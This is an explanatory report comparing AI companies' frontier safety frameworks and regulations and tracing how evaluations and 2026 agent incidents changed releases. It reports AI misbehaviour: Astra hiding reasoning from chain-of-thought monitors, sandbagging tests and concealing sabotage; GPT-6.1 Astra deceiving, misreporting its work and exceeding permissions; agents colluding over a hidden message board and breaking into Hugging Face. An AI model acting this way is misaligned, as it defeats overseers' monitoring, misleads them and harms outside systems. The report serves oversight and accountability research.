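| Who checks | Yearly outside check of procedure, outside review of some Risk Reports | Outside tests of security and safeguards, no audit of whether OpenAI follows its framework | Possible outside advice, no commitment to an audit |

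OpenAI's board had the clearer written power to overrule. Anthropic has the clearer decision-makers, since "leadership" could mean several people. (Any company's board can also dismiss its chief executive, but this is a drastic way to delay a model by a month.)

Anthropic's policy contains little about consequences, the part of accountability also lacking from NIST's Playbook. Anthropic promises proportionate corrective action if a reported breach is confirmed, but an executive who follows every step and then makes a reckless judgement has not clearly breached the policy.

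### How 12 frameworks scored

SaferAI compared the frameworks of the 12 companies that published one after promising to at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Its researchers wrote 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: how companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the whole process. Two researchers scored the frameworks from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may". Two others then checked the scores for consistency.

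| Framework | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% |

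The last row describes an imaginary company that adopts the best commitment anyone has made on each criterion. Its lead over the median is largest in governance, at 55 percentage points. SaferAI suggests this is because AI companies have not adopted the risk committees and audit departments that banks and airlines worked out how to set up long ago. Even the imaginary company reaches only 39% on risk analysis, which may need methods for frontier AI that nobody has invented yet.

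The individual governance scores show what is missing:

- **Risk officers.** Eight of the 12 frameworks scored 0% for an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic's, at 75%, described such a post in detail.
- **Risk committees.** G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, was the only one with a dedicated risk committee at management level.
- **Internal audit.** Seven frameworks scored 0%, including OpenAI's and Meta's. Microsoft scored highest with 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general internal audit.
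- **Risk culture.** NVIDIA led with 75% for building risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and running regular safety drills.
- **Speaking up.** Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI 75%. Most of the others scored 10% or less. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect people from retaliation.

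Companies seem more willing to write down how they will decide than to appoint someone who can object. Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50% for their go/no-go protocols, while seven scored 10% or less for having a function that challenges management.

These scores are weak evidence of how the companies behave, because SaferAI scored only their frameworks. It notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A careful company with a short framework would score badly. The criteria also give credit for a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could earn marks for a clear threshold that was far too high.

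The ranking also depends on the method. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The ranking also calls for caution because SaferAI helped write the G42 framework, which came third overall and second on governance.

Some of the documents are also out of date. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version has more detailed rules on reporting breaches but no longer includes the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do, so its total score could be higher or lower.

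### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

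Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and assess the risks again, and where necessary restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it.

The company defines "acceptable" itself, within limits. It has to describe measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify them. It also has to leave a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do. With a margin, the imaginary company might act at 25 successes instead of 30. The reported 30 would then already have been too many when the tester found that the true number was 45.

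By the time a model reaches the market, the company normally has to give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and how it made the decision. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is useful because it makes the executives say in advance what would change their minds. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has to update the report.

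Measure 1.3 deals with the framework itself. A company has to review it at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. A serious incident or a near miss can be such a reason. The review has two parts:

- **Adequacy.** The company asks whether its procedures suit its models and the way it expects to develop and sell them over the next year.
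- **Adherence.** It lists each occasion on which it broke its own rules, explains why, and writes a plan to put things right if the same could happen again.

The company must give reasons for each update in a changelog and send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days. The scheme's weakness is that the company reviews itself, so its list of breaches will omit any it doesn't notice.

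In Commitment 8, which covers people's roles, the European Commission largely follows the three lines model. It renames the roles "ownership", "support and monitoring", and "assurance", and adds oversight by a board committee or another suitable independent body. The executive in charge of support and monitoring, such as a chief risk officer, must not also run research or product development.

A company that follows this arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, can presume that it has satisfied Measure 8.1. It may choose another arrangement if responsibilities remain clear at every level. Measure 8.2 also requires the company to give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is sensible because a company can easily appoint a risk officer and then give her too few staff.

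Many of the frameworks that SaferAI scored would have struggled to meet this standard on paper, especially the seven with nothing on internal audit. Anthropic's case is less clear because SaferAI could not tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. In version 3.4 of the policy, the officer still both approves releases and oversees how the company carries out the policy.

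Measure 8.3 requires companies to "promote a healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of what this looks like. Leaders explain the framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. In anonymous surveys, staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it. They actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports. The company also tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks.

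These indicators reflect behaviour more directly than the policies NIST suggests, but they are only examples joined by "and/or". The measure sets no minimum score or survey frequency, and doesn't require a survey at all. Some indicators are also ambiguous. If nobody uses a reporting channel, staff may be afraid to use it, or there may have been nothing to report that year.

The Code contains no fines, but under the Act the Commission can, from August 2026, fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement also requires staff who can read a technical report and spot what is missing. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that the office lacked the capacity to follow developments at the frontier.

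### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

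Developers must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers regularly send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They also need an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers.

Under Californian law, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Under the EU Act, the same company could be fined up to $600 million. The Californian penalty may still have some effect through bad publicity and lawyers' caution, but it is unlikely to outweigh the cost of delaying an important model.

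The law also applies to whichever document the company designates. Anthropic writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy may meet some regulatory requirements, but that the company addresses definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, one of which it published in December 2025. A breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore not automatically a breach of Californian law.

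New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it largely follows the Californian model and applies to large developers. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

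The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump, who signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. SaferAI found that many frameworks lacked these measures, so the accord could matter if the companies carry it out.

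### Which duties bind a decision

The duties differ in whether they can stop a launch or only require someone to write about it.

| Duty | Effect on a release decision | If the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: proceed only if risks are acceptable | Can stop a release, by criteria the company wrote | Harder to show compliance with the AI Act, which allows large fines |
| Anthropic: delay highly capable models in two situations | Can stop a release, if the evidence about competitors fits | No penalty in the policy |
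| Anthropic: board and trust approve reports that rely on marginal risk | Gives two bodies a veto | No penalty in the policy |
| SB 53: follow the published framework | As strong as the framework's own wording | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Code: review the framework every year | None directly, but requires a plan to fix breaches | As for the first duty |
| SB 53: publish risk summaries | None, requires a document | Up to $1 million per violation |
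| White House accord | None that anyone can enforce | No legal penalty |

The fourth row depends most on how the company words its policy. In the version that SaferAI scored, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". It is hard to see how xAI could break a promise worded that way. The imaginary company's promise about tripling an amateur's chances would be far easier to enforce, because a prosecutor could compare it with the trial result and the launch date. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises therefore gives them a reason to promise less, or to move precise promises into a document that the law doesn't cover. Regulators could counter this by setting minimum requirements for what these policies contain, as the EU Code partly does by requiring measurable levels of risk and a safety margin.

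Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The requirement to hold back a model after a bad test result currently comes mainly from European rules. The American rules described here largely let the company decide whether to stop, unless its own framework already commits it to stopping.

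Duties that only require a document can still affect decisions indirectly. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an executive at the imaginary company knows that 45 volunteers succeeded, she would risk violating that rule by publishing a summary with the old figure of 30. She can still launch if the framework allows it, but she has to put the correct number on record.

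## Have evaluation results changed releases and procedures at leading AI companies?

Evaluation results have changed several releases at Anthropic and OpenAI, which have added safeguards, restricted access and, in one case, shelved a model shortly before its planned launch. It is much harder to show that a test result alone caused any of these changes, and nearly everything outsiders know about the decisions comes from the companies themselves. Companies have also released models that their own rules seemed to forbid, and several have rewritten their rules.

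### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Its policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. Earlier models had all run under level 2, which included training the models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons of mass destruction and guarding the models against opportunistic thieves. Opus 4 was released under level 3, and level 3 protections had to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states.

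According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company activated level 3 protections for Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required stricter protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold, and also for any model that Anthropic could not yet confirm was far enough below it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the time of the launch, cites a TIME report that evaluators found the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic thus treated the lack of a clear test result as a reason for caution. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on such questions.

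The new protections against misuse covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI filters that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones, and offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One of these limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic reported that to set up this limit it had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to other problems. This is a modest example of a safeguard changing how a company works beyond the model that prompted it.

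The decision applied to one model, and Anthropic said it might remove the protections if later tests showed that the model did not need them. But the company could reuse the classifiers and controls it had built.

It is less clear how much the tests of Opus 4 contributed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing earlier, when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need level 3 but the next ones looked increasingly likely to. The evaluation of Sonnet 3.7 may therefore have mattered as much as the tests of Opus 4, because it gave engineers time to build the protections. Law is an unlikely cause, since neither the EU Code nor California's SB 53 existed yet. Public scrutiny is more plausible, because Anthropic had publicly promised such protections since 2023 and critics would have noticed if it had skipped them.

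The protections also seem to have been a fairly small burden on Anthropic, which expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs and reported no delay to the launch. The case is good evidence that a test result can trigger safeguards a company has already prepared, but weak evidence that the company would hold back a model.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch for which it had to meet the level 3 security standard, Anthropic also revised its policy so that the standard no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders. A company may well learn while building a safeguard that part of the standard is unrealistic, but a promise gives less assurance if the company can narrow it just before it applies.

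### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as High in biology and chemistry. It said it was applying the safeguards for that level as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As with Opus 4, the company had prepared in advance, and in June, when its models were approaching the threshold, it had set out plans for stronger safeguards and wider testing.

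OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026, again as a precaution, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It had expected this too, writing in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. A model at that level can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws nobody has reported, or give real help with complex break-ins. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since. If so, the February rating started a standing practice that affected later models too.

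The same release is also one of the main cases against OpenAI. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that a High rating should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts in ways its developers did not intend. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies. OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

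OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the launch.

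Anthropic and OpenAI handled uncertainty in opposite ways in these cases. Anthropic added protections because it could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that required them. OpenAI lacked a good test for long-range autonomy, and on Gallagher's account the extra protections didn't apply. A company that must add protections unless it can show they aren't needed has a reason to build better tests, whereas under OpenAI's reading, lacking a test makes it easier to launch.

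### Astra and the first "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and expert opinion.

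OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent that takes actions by itself, including in training and tests. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still on hold. OpenAI attributed the pause to the test results. Axios, which OpenAI gave the story to first, gives the same reason in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

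By 1 September, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. The supporting tests are the most detailed public evidence for any of these decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser and operating system, and it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web file.

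OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It gave the model's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, and most users did not get them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra and similar models must now pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff may use them.

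Another obvious cause was a breach in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI named both the breach and the Astra evaluation as reasons for its new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Press coverage also cites both causes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to the breach in its headline and to Astra's test results in its summary.

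The effects of the evaluation and the Hugging Face incident can be partly separated, because OpenAI gave dates and reasons for some of the measures. The two-week pause in training followed the incident, as Seetharaman also reported on 1 September. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI gave the finding that Astra might be Critical as the reason for its strictest security rules, which cover Astra and all cyber-related work. On the day it announced that finding, it also made monitoring compulsory for all use of Astra with tools. The evaluation therefore probably caused the measures specific to Astra. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have acted as fast without a break-in the month before. SB 53 may also have mattered, but OpenAI's posts about Astra refer only to the company's own framework.

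OpenAI released Astra despite finding that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Astra was better at controlling this text and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide acts of sabotage.

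OpenAI answered that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. In other tests, Astra respected restrictions more often than its predecessor. In one that used tasks hard enough to encourage cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. This is a reasonable argument for releasing the model, but OpenAI also relied on monitoring as one of the safeguards for the release, and it promised only to keep investigating the decline.

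It is also unclear who inside OpenAI made these decisions. The company's posts use "we" throughout. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet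 the bar" on these points.

Of all the cases, this one comes closest to showing that an evaluation changed a decision, because it includes a planned launch, a test result and a cancellation. The model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not report which ones, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI set its standard for launch before or after seeing the results.

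Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new version was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A more persistent model may also be more likely to push past a limit. OpenAI had to decide how much of that risk to accept in exchange for persistence, which suggests that the test result informed a judgement rather than triggering an automatic rule.

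There are at least two other explanations for the decision. The first is that OpenAI wanted to avoid bad publicity. It was under heavy scrutiny after the summer's incidents, and days earlier it had disclosed another one, in which an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI said that agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but releasing a model known to overstep its permissions would still have been very hard to defend that week. On the other hand, the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to cancel a product.

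Second, these faults would also have annoyed customers. Someone who lets an agent work on their code for hours wants to know what it did, so a model that misreports its work is a worse product. Because safety and commercial interests largely agreed in this case, the shelving is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with an otherwise excellent model that could help someone grow a virus.

OpenAI returned to the decision on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It described GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its standards, which sounds more like a delay than a cancellation. It also said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements and a board committee may oversee them, which leaves open who is required to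 do so.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company also says that its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. The same article reports that Anthropic delayed the early training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. That rules out safety incidents as the cause but does not show that an evaluation was the reason.

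California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation comes from an opponent in court, but the lawsuit could eventually bring out internal records of decisions about development and safety, which would be better evidence than either side's statements.

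### Releases that went ahead

Other releases went ahead before the public could see the safety documents. In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published a model card, which summarises how a developer tested a model. Google said the early version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a comparable document and said it was not a frontier model.

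On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update, and that the public had used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

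A company that publishes a document late may still have run the tests. Google, for example, may have had good results for Deep Think that it had not yet published. These cases are better evidence about accountability to outsiders than about decisions inside the company.

xAI's case is more serious because the result was public and it broke a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it acts by itself, as coding models increasingly do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. xAI may have made the model more honest in general, or only honest enough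 to pass. One score just under the limit can't distinguish the two.

In all of these replies, the company accepts the rule but argues that it doesn't cover the release, because the version is experimental, the model is not at the frontier, the underlying model is old, or the product is only for coding. If a company decides which releases its rules cover, it can avoid a threshold without changing it.

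### Anthropic's own list of lapses

Companies sometimes report their own breaches. In October 2024, Anthropic published a new version of its policy and briefly described how it had fallen short of the old one. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and in some tests it had left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track its compliance.

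The three-day delay hardly matters. The missing techniques could have mattered more, because a company may clear a dangerous model if its tests understate what the model can do. This is a fairly convincing case of evaluation changing a procedure. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance, found gaps and changed its standing rules, and no law required it to do so or to publish the result. However, it responded partly by changing its behaviour and partly by changing the rules it had breached. The account is also Anthropic's own, so it covers only the lapses that the company noticed and chose to report.

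### The case for rough drafts

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published two months later, Karnofsky (2024) made a general case for releasing such policies early and revising them often. He is not a neutral observer, because he helped design Anthropic's original policy, is married to the company's president and later joined its staff.

Karnofsky contrasts AI with industries that have mature risk management. US nuclear regulators quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core. Drug regulators judge a new medicine by health effects defined before the study. The risks of AI are broader and vaguer. To manage the danger of biological weapons properly, a company would need to know which attackers an AI system could help, with which weapons, how much it would help them and which safeguards would stop them. There are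 no past attacks of this kind to study, and firm answers may come only once dangerous systems exist.

It could take decades to bring AI up to the standard of those industries, so Karnofsky finds it unattractive and unrealistic to delay AI until then, as some people want, or to delay regulation, as others do. He suggests that companies treat safety commitments as they treat software, by publishing a rough version, noticing what goes wrong and improving it. Google DeepMind, for example, called its first framework exploratory and said it expected it to change a lot. Karnofsky thinks critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

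This is a good argument for starting before the science is ready, but a weaker defence of any particular revision. When a company makes its software worse, customers complain or leave, which gives it a reason to improve the next version. Few customers would notice a worse safety policy, so rapid revision improves the policy only if something else gives the company a reason to make it better.

### Weaker wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

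xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, so SaferAI could compare the versions. xAI replaced its February 2025 version in August 2025, and Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to 3.0.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment | No commitment, but outsiders "may" get unredacted documents |
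| xAI: contacting law enforcement | "Immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind: updating its written argument that a model is safe | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: threshold for automated AI research | For example, doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
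| Google DeepMind: comparison with competitors | No provision | Small added risk can help justify a release |

SaferAI says the companies may have learned that their first commitments were badly calibrated, or they may have changed only what they publish, not what they do internally. Outsiders cannot tell which, because neither company explained its changes when it made them.

Some of these changes are easier to excuse than others. Nobody can reliably measure whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so that number could have been dropped because the company learned it was unworkable. The councils may have disappeared in a reorganisation. The change from "will" to "may" is harder to excuse, since no discovery about AI would make it a mistake to promise to update a safety argument. No public evidence links any of these changes to an evaluation result. xAI's revision came a week before it released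 Grok Code Fast 1, so commercial considerations may have influenced the timing.

OpenAI's first framework, SaferAI notes, included a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk as they emerged, but a later version dropped it. None of the 12 current frameworks scores above 10% on looking for unknown risks.

xAI and Google DeepMind do well on Karnofsky's questions about how often companies revise their frameworks, but badly on those about showing what they have resolved. SaferAI suggests that the frameworks may work better for internal learning than for external accountability. These uses conflict because a company that can easily revise its policy to reflect what it has learned can also easily revise it to avoid a commitment. SB 53, which took effect after both companies' revisions, now requires large developers to explain significant changes, which should at least make these two kinds of revision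 easier to tell apart.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and publicly explained why. SaferAI describes the explanation as extensive and cites it as proof that companies can revise their frameworks more openly.

Karnofsky's explanation is the most relevant to whether evaluation improves a company's culture. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a test had shown that a model was over the policy's capability threshold, Anthropic would have had to slow down at great expense while its competitors carried on, and everyone who judged the tests knew this. Karnofsky says he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but he thinks the pressure was real.

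On this account, the revision is an example of learning. Harsher automatic consequences for a bad result give staff more reason to find a good one, so a softer rule might produce more honest tests. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a tester is punished for reporting her own error.

The other reading is that Anthropic retreated when its promise started to get expensive. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate limits on returns. Gallagher adds that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53 was much thinner, so the law did not stop the company from weakening its main policy. In her view, the policy failed because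 it bound only Anthropic.

The two readings share most of the facts, including that the pledge was a burden on Anthropic and that competition made it a heavier one. They differ on whether Anthropic should have kept the pledge anyway or relieved the pressure on its testers in another way, such as letting outsiders judge the results while leaving the pledge in place. Karnofsky's explanation would be more persuasive if Anthropic's tests now produced more results that are inconvenient for the company. Either way, evaluation influenced the rules, though in an unwelcome direction, because Anthropic's expectation that its future models would fail the test helped lead it to remove the consequence of failing.

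OpenAI has been tightening its rules. On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. It said it was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules. By November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is. OpenAI says this tightening began with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which no scheduled evaluation had predicted.

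## What did companies change after the AI agent incidents of 2026, and why?

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training reached outside computer systems without permission, and in some cases broke into them. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on 30 July, and Meta said that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing. A company can explain away a bad test result more easily than an incident like these, because an incident has victims, and prosecutors and journalists ask questions about it. If companies learn more from accidents than from tests, that should be visible in what they changed during these months.

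### How OpenAI missed its early warnings

OpenAI published its account of the breach on 26 August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The table shows how the warnings moved through the company.

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders handling the July problems still did not know about the message board |
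| 27 June | A security tool flagged odd activity, which responders traced to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, closed the known routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
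| 19 July | A security tool flagged odd activity again | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. In May, the finding did not reach the people who needed it. In June, it reached staff who could have recommended stopping the test, but they saw no reason to. In early July, the company acted, but it closed only the routes it knew about and did not realise that the agents were cooperating. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after testing resumed.

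OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have" done so and that weak escalation contributed to the incident. The second wording is a stronger admission, because it implies that staff already had enough information to act. Eight days earlier, Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) had still described the message board as unknown to OpenAI's employees.

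### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let outsiders look at the evidence. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at its offices for six days in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

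The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had selected the data and then to supply a fuller set after they pointed out gaps. This reflects well on OpenAI, but it also shows how much outside investigators depend on the company for their evidence.

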